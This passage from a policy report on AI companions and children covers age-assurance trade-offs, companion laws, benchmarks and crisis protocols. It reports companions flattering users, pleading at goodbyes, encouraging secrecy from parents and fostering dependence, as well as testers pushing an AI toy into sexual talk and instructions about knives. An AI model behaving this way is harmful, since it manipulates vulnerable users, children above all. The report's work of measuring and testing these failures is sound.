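| Britain's Online Safety Act | Protection from listed harmful content, on services the Act covers | Nobody |

Excluding children is the simplest policy to state, because the operator doesn't have to decide which replies are safe for a 13-year-old. Common Sense Media recommended in 2025 that nobody under 18 use AI companions. Character.AI came close to excluding them that November, when it began restricting open-ended chat for minors and steered them towards more structured features such as interactive stories.

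Teenagers in the Drexel study mostly accepted that younger users needed protection from sexual content, but they objected to losing everything else. One had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. That user may have been relying on it too much, but a sudden ban doesn't connect them with a counsellor. An operator that decides to exclude children should give them the same notice, records and human help as adults facing a shutdown, and arguably more.

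A restricted version of an AI companion keeps what helps children and removes particular dangers. It takes the most work, because someone has to list the dangers. New York's list is so long that its critics think it removes the help too. China's list is shorter on this point. Under it, Ben could talk to an AI tutor or adventurer, but not to an AI girlfriend or a replica of his dead grandfather.

Australian and British rules focus more on harmful material than on the relationship a companion forms with a child. Australia's eSafety Commissioner registered codes in 2025 that require companion services to check ages before giving access to sexual content or material that encourages self-harm, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A companion that never mentions sex could tell a girl it can't cope without her and still comply. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has said that the Online Safety Act covers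 services where users share chatbots with one another, as on Character.AI, and those that can produce pornography. A private chatbot with neither feature could fall outside the Act. The British government said in February 2026 that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, so an operator with British users should check which of those duties now apply. Those duties still wouldn't cover a persona that is possessive but produces nothing illegal.

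Relying on parental controls respects differences between families, but few parents use them. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and that roughly 400,000 of them, or 2%, had accounts linked to a parent's. Parents also can't control what they don't know about. If Garcia's account is right, Sewell's parents noticed that something was wrong, got professional help and took his phone away without understanding what he was attached to.

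Whether protections are on by default matters more than whether parents can change them. If 2% of parents ever open the settings page, protections that start switched on, as under Adam's Law, stay on for at least 98% of the children the operator has identified, while protections that start switched off reach at most 2% of them.

The CHATBOT Act, a federal bill from April 2026, would let parents disable rewards and push notifications. That would change nothing for most children, because most parents wouldn't do it. New York's 2024 law on social media feeds is a better model for companions because it bars notifications about those feeds to minors between midnight and 6 am unless a parent agrees. A sensible default for Ben would stop the companion from messaging him first, day or night, except with reminders he has set. S9051B's rule on content would do part of this, since it would stop "Are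 you still sad about Friday?" but not "Your story has a new chapter!"

### Why California's first attempt failed

California nearly adopted a much stricter rule in 2025. AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering a companion to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, including encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexual conversation, and putting validation ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He supported its aim but thought restrictions so broad might unintentionally ban minors from using these tools altogether.

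He had a point about the wording. Because a language model's replies vary, someone who tries enough times will get almost any model to flatter a child. An operator can make that rare but can't honestly call it unforeseeable. A cautious lawyer would therefore have told every company to turn away under-18s, including those who wanted help with math homework. Supporters of the bill could answer that a company unable to make a companion safe for children shouldn't offer it to them. That argument is strong for a romance app but weak for a general-purpose assistant.

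The same day, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires notices and a crisis protocol. Adam's Law followed in September 2026. CalMatters publishes drafts showing that legislators changed Adam's Law several times. The earliest versions had no general duty of safety. An amendment added a duty to ensure that a companion posed no unreasonable risk of the listed harms to a minor, but legislators later removed it, along with punitive damages for families and an annual public report on the audits. The final law consists mostly of a list of reasonable measures, a risk assessment and an outside audit.

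New York's S9051B then revived some of what Newsom had rejected. It repeats AB 1064's phrase about engagement that "supersedes" safety guardrails almost word for word, and its test of what a feature does "at any point" is about as strict as AB 1064's. Levy quotes Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, calling S9051B "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country".

### Finding out who is a child

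Every rule in the table depends on age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying whether a user is a child.

The cheapest way to check a user's age is to ask, but this only stops children who answer honestly. Under the New York State Senate's text, until the attorney general's detailed rules are in force, an operator may accept a user's claim to be a minor but not a claim to be an adult. This is a sensible distinction because few adults have a reason to pose as minors.

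Apps can also get a user's age bracket from the device or app store. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires an app to request it from the operating system or app store when someone downloads and opens the app. The family enters an age once, at set-up, and no app needs to see a birth certificate. But the signal will be wrong if someone enters a false age or a child borrows a parent's tablet. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, recommends a lighter version in which parents can switch on a "child flag" that apps must respect. This collects the least data of any method, but it protects only children whose parents switch it on.

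Age estimation software infers a person's age from their face, voice or behaviour. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST reported average errors of about three years for face-based software on visa photographs. Software with errors of that size can tell a 9-year-old from a 30-year-old but cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. OpenAI estimates ChatGPT users' ages from how they use their accounts, gives them the under-18 version when the estimate is uncertain, and lets adults correct a mistake with a selfie or an identity document.

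Identity documents are the most accurate way to check age, provided they belong to the person using them, but they are also the most dangerous to store. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that attackers might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to dispute a decision about their age. To limit this risk, New York requires operators to offer more than one way to check age, at least one of which must avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information immediately after the check and may not use it for anything else.

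### Errors among a million users

The Drexel researchers' classifier gives a rough idea of how estimating age from text can go wrong. In a test on 1,000 posts, it recognised 74% of those labelled as written by teenagers. Judging from the other scores they report, it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the rest.

Suppose a companion has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18, and the operator uses software with those error rates. The software will flag 74,000 children and miss 26,000, who then get the adult product. It will also flag 14,400 adults, so about one in six of the people it restricts will be an adult. If only 20,000 of the million users are children, it will still flag nearly 16,000 adults, which is more than the number of children it catches.

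These rates come from single Reddit posts, and the researchers couldn't confirm who had written them. An operator with months of conversation might do better, though it might do worse with a child who has learned not to mention school.

The alternative is to give everyone the child version until they show they are adults. No published trial gives error rates for companions under that rule, so this example assumes that 70% of adults complete an age check and 5% of children pass one using someone else's face or document.

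| | Flag suspected children | Protect everyone until they pass a check |
|---|---|---|
| Children who get the adult version | 26,000 | 5,000 |
| Adults who get the child version | 14,400 | 270,000 |

The second column roughly matches New York's approach. It protects 21,000 children but restricts about 256,000 more adults, most of whom could lift the restriction with a face scan but choose not to. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the child version leaves out. Restricting 270,000 adults does no harm if their companions lose only pleading goodbyes and unrequested sexual advances, but it does a lot of harm if the companions lose memory, opinions and any hint of friendship.

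An operator should apply as many protections as it can to all users. The short list of limits that suit adults, such as no threats of self-harm and no urging of secrecy, would have covered many of the worst exchanges in both lawsuits, and it requires no age check. Operators would then need age assurance only for the remaining limits, chiefly those on romance, sexual content and long-term memory, so mistaking a child for an adult, or an adult for a child, would do less damage.

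In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not reduce adults to reading only what is fit for children. A law that imposed New York's whole list on adults, with no way to opt out, would probably face the same objection.

### Toys that talk

A talking teddy bear needs no age check because it is clearly meant for children. In November 2025, testers from US PIRG, a consumer group, got an AI bear called Kumma to discuss sexual topics and explain where to find knives and matches. Its maker, FoloToy, took it off sale but resumed sales soon afterwards.

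That is good evidence that one toy had poor safeguards, but it doesn't show how such toys affect children, and hardly any evidence does. The case for caution rests on the users' age, since a four-year-old can't read a notice and may think even an ordinary teddy bear is alive.

New York's act seems to cover these toys, because its broad definition makes no exception for play. If so, from January an AI bear may not suggest that it is alive, say that it is the child's friend or remember the next day that her hamster died. Children have always pretended that their bears were alive, but an AI bear can tell them that it is. Parents who worry about a machine posing as a friend will welcome the restrictions.

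### Privacy, lost help and difficult parents

Industry and civil-liberties groups make overlapping objections to these measures. Ambrose argues that legislators are copying measures that failed on social media, and advises against age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits and bans for minors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, sued to stop a Texas law that would have made app stores verify every user's age. A federal judge blocked the law in December 2025, comparing it to making bookshops check customers' ages at the door. The ruling is preliminary and later rulings could change it, and the law was much broader than any rule for companions.

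Their privacy argument against age checks is serious, as the Discord breach shows, but it is less persuasive from companies that already store children's private disclosures, such as a girl's account of her parents' divorce. Deletion rules, a choice of methods, and checks by an outside firm that tells the company only that a user is over 18 reduce the added risk but don't remove it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raises a harder problem. Some adults need to talk anonymously, and even a careful check requires them to trust a stranger first. Protections that apply to all users help here too, because they leave fewer reasons to require a check.

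Losing access to help matters most for children with nowhere else to go, and parental control can be dangerous for the same children. The user who tried out new pronouns may have had good reasons for not trying them at home first. If a parent must approve an account, a violent father can refuse, or can approve it and then read every word. Ambrose's preference for parental controls doesn't solve this problem. Adam's Law doesn't fully solve it either, since a 17-year-old in foster care with no linked parent can't lift the time limits even for a good reason. The best compromise is to let parents set limits without seeing conversations, and to keep any exception for crisis alerts narrow. A child should also be able to ask about abuse and get a proper answer whatever the settings.

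Some children will get round any rule. Users in the Drexel study copied their conversations into other accounts, and one used a coding tool to build a replacement for a service that was down. Character.AI's former users could move to an app with no safeguards. Surveys before and after a ban could show how many did, but nobody seems to have published one. Child-safety advocates reply that shops still refuse to sell alcohol to 14-year-olds, although some get hold of it. That argument works when children have no alternative, but if they can switch to a worse companion, a strict rule on large, visible operators may send the most attached children to the least careful companies unless regulators also enforce it against small operators.

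Ambrose objects to "nebulous definitions of 'harm'", which is a fair criticism of AB 1064 and parts of New York's act, but not of rules such as "no notifications at night" or "memory off unless a parent turns it on". Ambrose also lists sycophancy among the things policymakers should not "scapegoat", but the evidence is against ITIF on this point. A single flattering conversation made adults surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, and 13-year-olds are unlikely to be more resistant.

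## Testing conduct, detecting dependence and responding to crises

A rule against flattering 13-year-olds protects them only if the companion follows it, and nobody can tell from its instructions whether it does. So the operator has to run a great many test conversations before release. After release, the operator also has to identify users who are becoming dependent or are in danger, using software that raises far more false alarms than true ones.

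### Scripts, simulated users and graders

In the simplest test, a tester sends a scripted message, such as "I think I'll log off now", several hundred times and checks each reply. Scripts suit tests of narrow rules because every version of the product receives the same message. They work badly for longer conversations because they can't respond to what the companion writes.

Developers therefore test companions with simulated users. A second language model plays a person with a history and a reason for talking. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) give their simulated user a hidden goal of drawing out a particular failure. It must make certain moves at set turns, such as disputing the last answer, and it improvises the rest. The set moves make results easier to compare. When the researchers repeated a scenario without them,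 pairs of conversations differed 18.9% of the time in the planned ground they covered, compared with 6.1% of the time with set moves.

Simulated users can sound realistic and still give misleading test results. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found that existing simulators imitate people's style well, but that AI agents' successes and failures with them don't match those with real users. Their evidence comes from agents that carry out tasks, and the gap could be wider for companions, since a model playing a lonely person loses nothing by logging off. An operator can check for this gap by comparing its simulated results with chats that users have agreed to share.

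A third model usually grades the transcripts, and its verdicts need checking too. ImpactBench's grader agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. The 83.3% figure seems to rest on only about 36 conversations, which would give it a margin of error of 12 points either way. When the researchers ran the grader three times on the same 240 conversations, its verdict changed at least once in 17.5% of them.

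The experts also disagreed with one another. On four criteria that several of them judged, pairs gave the same verdict 44% to 73% of the time. By contrast, the two people who graded replies to goodbyes for De Freitas and colleagues almost always agreed. They had drawn up the categories together, which helps, but judging whether a reply makes it harder to leave is also simpler than judging whether it supports someone's learning. Rules about specific behaviour will give operators more reliable tests.

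A grader's mistakes can badly distort a low failure rate. Suppose Theo makes users feel guilty in 2% of test conversations, and the grader catches 90% of these but wrongly fails 5% of the others. It will report a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true one. If people have graded a sample by hand, the operator knows both error rates and can correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 2%

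Another way to test a grader is to plant known failures. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a testbed that inserts manipulative messages at chosen turns of an otherwise natural conversation, such as five in a 15-turn chat about planning a trip. Because the researchers know where each message is, they can count how many a grader or a person finds.

### What the benchmarks find

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. It has 368 prompts covering 31 companionship behaviours, and labels each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4). The reinforcing label does not mean a reply is bad. When Theo sympathises with Mara about her sister, he reinforces companionship, which is the service she pays for. An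 operator using INTIMA has to decide which of the 31 behaviours its policy forbids.

DarkBench, also from 2025, covers dark patterns more broadly. Its 660 prompts test for six, including sycophancy, attempts to keep users talking and favouring the developer's own products. Both benchmarks mostly score single replies, and developers have since replaced most of the models originally tested.

A more recent benchmark, ImpactBench, tested ten models in October 2026, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in conversations of up to six turns. One part covers 12 harmful behaviours related to emotional dependence, such as claiming to understand the user as no one else does or encouraging secrecy from parents. On average, the models avoided the harmful behaviour in 35% of conversations. The best, Claude Sonnet 5, avoided it in 43 of 72 (60%).

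The models did even worse on some behaviours. Each behaviour had 60 test conversations, across three scenarios, two age groups and ten models. The models avoided pet names and endearments in eight (13%) and avoided prompting the user to carry on or come back in only one. When nearly every model fails nearly every time, an auditor should read the transcripts before drawing conclusions, because the criterion may be counting harmless remarks such as "Let me know how it goes" as failures. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recommend such a check for another of their tests, on planning, in which no model ever avoided the harmful behaviour.

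These rates don't measure how often the models behave this way in ordinary use. The simulated users were trying to cause failures, and experts judged that 71% of a sample put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The researchers also tested the models without the personas, memory and safeguards of a finished companion, any of which could raise or lower the rates.

ImpactBench ran matching scenarios with teenagers and adults. On three helpful behaviours connected with dependence, the models succeeded in 59% of conversations with teenagers and 67% with adults, a difference of seven conversations in 90 that chance could easily produce. ImpactBench found no clear difference by age on the 12 harmful behaviours. An operator that admits children can't assume that its model will become more careful when a conversation shows that the user is 14.

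The benchmark scores helpful and harmful behaviour separately, and operators should do the same. Across all subjects, the models behaved helpfully in 69% of tests and avoided harmful behaviour in 53%. A companion that comforts Mara well and then tells her that Ana will never understand her would look acceptable if the two scores were averaged.

### How many conversations are enough

Suppose an auditor says goodbye to an app 200 times and finds that 74 of the replies, or 37%, are manipulative. A different 200 goodbyes would give a slightly different result. The standard error is √(0.37 × 0.63 ÷ 200), or 3.4 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 7 points. The app's true rate is probably between 30% and 44%.

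De Freitas and colleagues' audit of 200 goodbyes per app is precise enough to establish that an app has a problem, but often too imprecise to rank it against the others. PolyBuzz's rate was two points higher than Talkie's, but the margin of error on that difference is nearly 10 points, so the audit can't show which is worse. The gap between Replika, at 31%, and Chai, at 13.5%, is too large to be chance.

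The audit found no manipulative replies in 200 goodbyes to Flourish, the wellness app, but it can't rule out a rate of up to about 1.5%. An app with a 1.5% rate would still have about a 5% chance of giving 200 clean replies in a row (0.985^200). With 100,000 goodbyes a day, that app would send about 1,500 manipulative replies daily.

When every test comes back clean, dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 clean conversations, and ruling out one in 100,000 takes 300,000. Operators in New York have reason to want such estimates, since S9051B covers prohibited outputs "at any point". They can generate 300,000 conversations fairly cheaply with simulated users. But if the grader wrongly fails 1% of them, someone will have to read 3,000 transcripts to find out whether any failure was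 real.

These calculations assume that the conversations are independent. If an auditor says goodbye 20 times to each of ten characters, and some characters are much clingier than others, replies from the same character will be correlated. With a moderate correlation of 0.2, the 200 replies give only as much information as about 42 independent ones, and the 7-point margin of error grows to about 15 points. On a platform with millions of characters, it is better to test 200 characters once each. Some should be obscure, because De Freitas and colleagues chose from popular characters and a platform's moderators probably check those first.

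### Why single messages miss slow change

In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user complained that a sister had answered a story about stress at work with unwanted advice, then asked Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood better than the sister did. Gemini distinguished its replies from human understanding, and a test that stopped there would have recorded a pass. When the user pressed the point, Gemini described itself as a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation", while still acknowledging that it had no human empathy.

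Earlier messages can also change how a model responds to a later one. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) built conversations in which simulated people confided at different depths, from public facts to painful fears. They gave each model matched messages after different histories, so that differences in the replies would come from what the person had said earlier. Across four models and 26 measures of behaviour, 119 of 832 comparisons (14%) showed a clear difference. The models changed most often in whether they accepted or challenged the person's account of events.

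The total amount of confiding seemed to matter more than any single revelation. Changing only the deepest point of the conversation made a clear difference in 1% to 2% of comparisons, while changing both how deeply and how long people confided made a difference in 20%. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of duration from that of depth or of how recent the confidences were. Still, the result suggests that testing a companion with one very sad message will reveal little about how it treats someone who has been sad for a month.

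The effects also lasted. When the researchers followed a period of deep confiding with four turns of small talk, 30 of the 38 differences present at the end of the confiding were still detectable, typically at 58% of their original size. In one conversation, a simulated student mentioned panic attacks and then moved on to practical matters. When the student later needed to find a project rubric, GPT-5.6 Sol brought up what to do if searching for it caused another attack. Some people would find that considerate, and others would wish they had never mentioned the attacks.

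Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with people who had given emotional support in an existing set of conversations. All eight agreed with the user more than the people did, and did more to keep the conversation going. On several behaviours, the models differed from people most consistently when the user stopped confiding and turned to lighter subjects. Test designers tend to concentrate on the moment of greatest distress, but they should also check whether the companion lets the user change the subject.

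Six or even sixty turns are few compared with Mara's year of evenings. An operator could adapt Kwok and colleagues' method by generating a hundred days of conversation, loading them into the companion's memory and sending the same message on day 1, day 30 and day 100. The companion has drifted if it answers "Ana's cancelled again" with "Did she say why?" on day 1 and "She always does this to you" on day 100.

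### Detecting dependence in real conversations

After release, the operator can look for signs of dependence in what people write. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far. It uses 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding any that were only role-play. Drawing on earlier research, it lists 14 behaviours connected with overreliance, such as letting the AI judge one's feelings, calling it the only one who can help, or returning compulsively. A separate list covers 35 resulting harms to the person, such as distress, loss of autonomy or withdrawal from friends.

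At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations, but in only 10% of users' messages. Five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed any of these behaviours. The researchers found harm in 12 conversations (10.5%).

The 63% is not a rate of dependence, because the two most common behaviours were sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, which are what people download these apps to do. Nguyen and colleagues stress that neither is harmful in itself, and that what matters is how the behaviours combine and recur. Some of the harms are also debatable. One woman felt bad after a conversation made her realise that she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests, and the researchers counted that as a negative emotion arising from the AI relationship. Dependence is also listed as both a form of overreliance and a harm, so some of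 the overlap between the two follows from the definitions.

The team then tested whether three open models could recognise the 14 behaviours. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged messages that are correct with the share of true cases found. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up reached 0.70, the team's minimum for satisfactory detection. None reached it for statements that the person no longer needed to talk to others (five cases) or for compulsive return (one case). These are among the clearest signs of isolation and loss of control, but with so few cases the test is weak evidence of whether software could learn to detect them.

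The successful detectors would probably score lower in ordinary use, because Nguyen and colleagues tested each one on sets with one true example for every four other messages. The detector for claims that the AI was uniquely able to meet someone's needs, for example, had an F1 of 0.957, but the full collection contained only 16 such claims among 12,726 messages. A detector that caught 15 of the 16 and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages would have an F1 of about 0.95 on the balanced test. On the full collection, it would flag 142 messages, 127 of them wrongly. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading their scores as estimates of accuracy in ordinary use. They also used the same data to choose the best of many set-ups for each behaviour and to score it, which tends to inflate the scores.

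The study also could not follow dependence as it develops, because half of the 63 people whose records had usable dates had donated a history spanning about two and a half hours or less. An operator has years of dated conversations and could test whether a pattern in March predicts that someone will be worse off in September.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show heightened emotional attachment. It also estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The two groups partly overlap.

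Such low figures depend heavily on the detector's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms alone would equal 0.1% of users, two-thirds of the published estimate. If it missed half of the true cases, the real figure could be much higher. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to find enough true cases, and that the estimates might change materially. The estimates have also aged. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new estimate of how many were attached to it.

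OpenAI's measures of improvement show why human graders still matter. On hard test conversations about emotional reliance, its automated grader found that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version, which means failures fell by 94%. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found only 42% fewer undesirable answers. One would expect the clinicians to find the larger gain, because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already described the first GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. The two tests used different conversations, so they aren't strictly comparable, but an outsider should trust the automated figure less.

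The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Since experts disagreed about a quarter of the time, an operator can't expect software to settle these questions.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an operator screens a million users for dependence, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are dependent. Its detector identifies 90% of these people and clears 99% of everyone else. The detector's two rates are invented and optimistic.

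| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |

Only about 12% of the people the detector flags are dependent, even though it classifies almost everyone correctly. It flags 90% of dependent users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, but so few users are dependent that the false alarms far outnumber the correct flags.

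If a stricter detector cleared 99.9% of people who aren't dependent and still caught 90% of those who are, about 57% of its flags would be correct. The operator could instead wait for a second flag. If the detector's mistakes were independent from one week to the next, 92% of people flagged twice would be true cases, though the number of dependent people missed would rise from 150 to 285. In practice the mistakes would often repeat, because someone who jokes every night that she'd die without Theo will be flagged every week.

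Human review can't make up for a weak detector at this scale. On a service with 900 million weekly users, the same rates would produce about 10 million flags a week. Reading them at five minutes each would take more than 20,000 full-time staff.

### Matching the response to the signal

Whether an operator should act on a flag depends on how the action affects people who didn't need it. If 12% of flags are correct, the operator reaches 7.4 people by mistake for each dependent person it reaches. Acting is worthwhile only if it helps the dependent person more than 7.4 times as much as it harms each person flagged by mistake. A kind question easily meets that condition, but calling the user's mother does not.

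Nguyen and colleagues recommend responses proportionate to the evidence, and say that automated detection alone should never justify a high-stakes response. The table applies that principle.

| Signal | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| One remark, such as "You're the only one I talk to" | An ordinary warm reply that leaves room for other people |
| Repeated requests for the companion to judge the user's feelings or relationships | The companion asks for the user's own view before giving one |
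| Several signs over weeks, such as lost sleep and cancelled plans | A private check-in from the app, with optional time limits; no sales offers or unprompted messages |
| The user says they want to cut down and can't | Practical help to do so, and details of human support |
| A possible reference to suicide | A direct question and a crisis line, at once |
| A stated plan, or an attempt under way | Urgent human review; contact with emergency services or a chosen person if the danger is real |

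For the second signal, Theo might write, "That's the third time today you've asked me if Ana's angry. What's your own guess?" This would do Mara no harm if the detector was wrong. A message announcing that she "may be emotionally dependent" would embarrass her if the detector was wrong and might drive her away if it was right.

The companion responds quickly to a possible reference to suicide, even though the signal is weak, because showing a phone number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, while missing someone who does could be fatal. But repeated false alarms also do harm, because a woman who gets a helpline number whenever she mentions her dead mother will stop mentioning her.

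Some people will fairly object that the operator should not decide how much they may rely on a companion. A disabled man who talks to one for four hours a day because few people visit him will show many of the signs Nguyen and colleagues list, and he may be making the best of his circumstances. A check-in should ask whether he is happy with how things are and accept a yes. If he agrees, the operator can ask again in three months.

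### What happens in a crisis

A crisis protocol has to work within minutes. Suppose Mara writes to her AI companion, Theo, at 1 am, "I've decided. I'm not going to be here next week." She could mean suicide or a holiday, so the detector should analyze the message together with earlier ones. It should also run separately from the persona, because a character designed to be playful may treat the message as part of a game.

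In his first reply, Theo should drop the jokes and any story in progress, and ask Mara plainly whether she is thinking about killing herself. If she says yes or doesn't answer, he should give her a crisis line that works where she lives, with a button to call or text it. He can keep his name and his warmth, because if he suddenly switched to standard text, Mara could feel that the one listener awake at that hour had gone. He should stay in the conversation while she decides whether to call, without suggesting that she can talk to him instead.

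Referring someone to a crisis line may not be enough. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine towards help more than 100 times. If a user ignores the crisis line's number twice and the danger seems to be growing, a trained person should review the conversation rather than leaving the chatbot to show the number again.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a system that lets an adult user name another adult as a trusted contact. That person has a week to accept the role. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case. If they judge the concern to be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in-app notification. According to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional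 trusted contact for mental health crises*, the message includes none of the chat, and OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour.

The design deals sensibly with false alarms, because a person checks each flag before alerting the contact the user chose. But it protects only people who set it up in advance. Someone with nobody to name can't use it, and such people are common among those who rely most on a companion. An hour is also a long time for someone in immediate danger, so the crisis line has to appear without waiting for the review.

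Warning the user first is harder to judge. It respects Mara's wishes and gives her a chance to ring Ana herself, but it might lead her to stop talking or deny everything. OpenAI could learn which response is more common by following up with warned users who agree to it.

### What the laws require

California's SB 243 prohibits operators from offering a companion to users of any age without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and operators must publish it on their websites. New York's 2025 law also requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Neither law requires operators to contact anyone or have a person review the conversation.

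From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The count will be hard to interpret. An operator might report 50,000 because many of its users are in distress, because its detector works well, or because the detector mistakes remarks like "this exam is killing me" for crises. Regulators would learn more if operators also published how often referrals were mistaken in a human-checked sample and how many test cases the system missed.

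Adam's Law adds a step for children but lets the operator choose between notifying a linked parent and giving the child direct access to a crisis line. Operators will probably prefer the crisis line because it is cheaper, works for children who have no linked parent, and avoids telling a parent what the child said about them. But a frightened 15-year-old can close the window, and then nobody who could stay with him that night will know he is in crisis.

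An operator would do better to build both options and choose between them case by case. If Ben describes a plan and nothing suggests danger at home, the operator should alert his parent and show him the crisis line. If he says that his father hits him, the operator should show him the crisis line and have a trained person decide who else to contact. ChatGPT already sends parents safety notifications about teenagers whose accounts are linked to theirs.

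China's Interim Measures go further and require providers to intervene. Under the December 2025 draft, when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a person would take over the conversation and the provider would try to reach a guardian or emergency contact. This addresses the main weakness of the American laws, under which an operator can comply while its software keeps repeating a phone number. But it requires trained staff at all hours and leads providers to collect contact details in advance. A provider that fears punishment for missing a case may also call families on weak evidence.

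The best American rule would probably fall between these approaches. It would require prompt human review when the danger appears serious, and let the reviewer decide whether to contact someone.

### Privacy and the cases that detectors miss

Software can only detect dependence by reading conversations that people believed were private. Some people will say less once they know the companion can raise an alarm. Operators should disclose the monitoring anyway, because someone who discovers it after a call from the police is unlikely to confide in anything again.

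The flags are sensitive, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against using them for personalisation or to increase engagement. An operator should keep them away from the persona and the sales team, and delete a weak flag after a few weeks unless it recurs. It can also run the detector on its own computers, as these researchers did, so that no outside company receives the chats. Mara's conversations also contain a lot about Ana, who never agreed to any of this.

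Missed cases are much harder to count than false alarms. In the example of a million users, the detector cleared 988,665, of whom 150, or about one in 6,600, are dependent. A reviewer who read the conversations of 1,000 cleared users chosen at random would probably find no missed cases and might conclude that there are none. User surveys, complaints and reports from families can reveal some of them. Whenever an operator finds one, it should search for others with the same pattern.

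Signs of a crisis may be hardest to detect in role-play. Nguyen and colleagues excluded 41 transcripts of pure storytelling because the words might not reflect what the user felt. That was reasonable for their study, but Sewell Setzer talked mostly to fictional characters, and a detector that ignores fiction would miss much of what happens on Character.AI. If it took all fiction literally, though, it would send helpline numbers to teenagers who are only writing a tragedy. The companion could step out of the story once and ask, "Is this just the character, or is some of it you?"

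Operators can also run drills in which a tester with an ordinary account writes as a user in danger at 3 am on a Sunday. The operator records how long the crisis line takes to appear and how long a person takes to respond. The drills should include a message in Spanish, a hint spread over three days, a threat inside a story and someone who is only complaining about an exam. At least one should come after a hundred days of saved conversation, when the companion has learned a great deal about the user, who has had time to grow attached to it.
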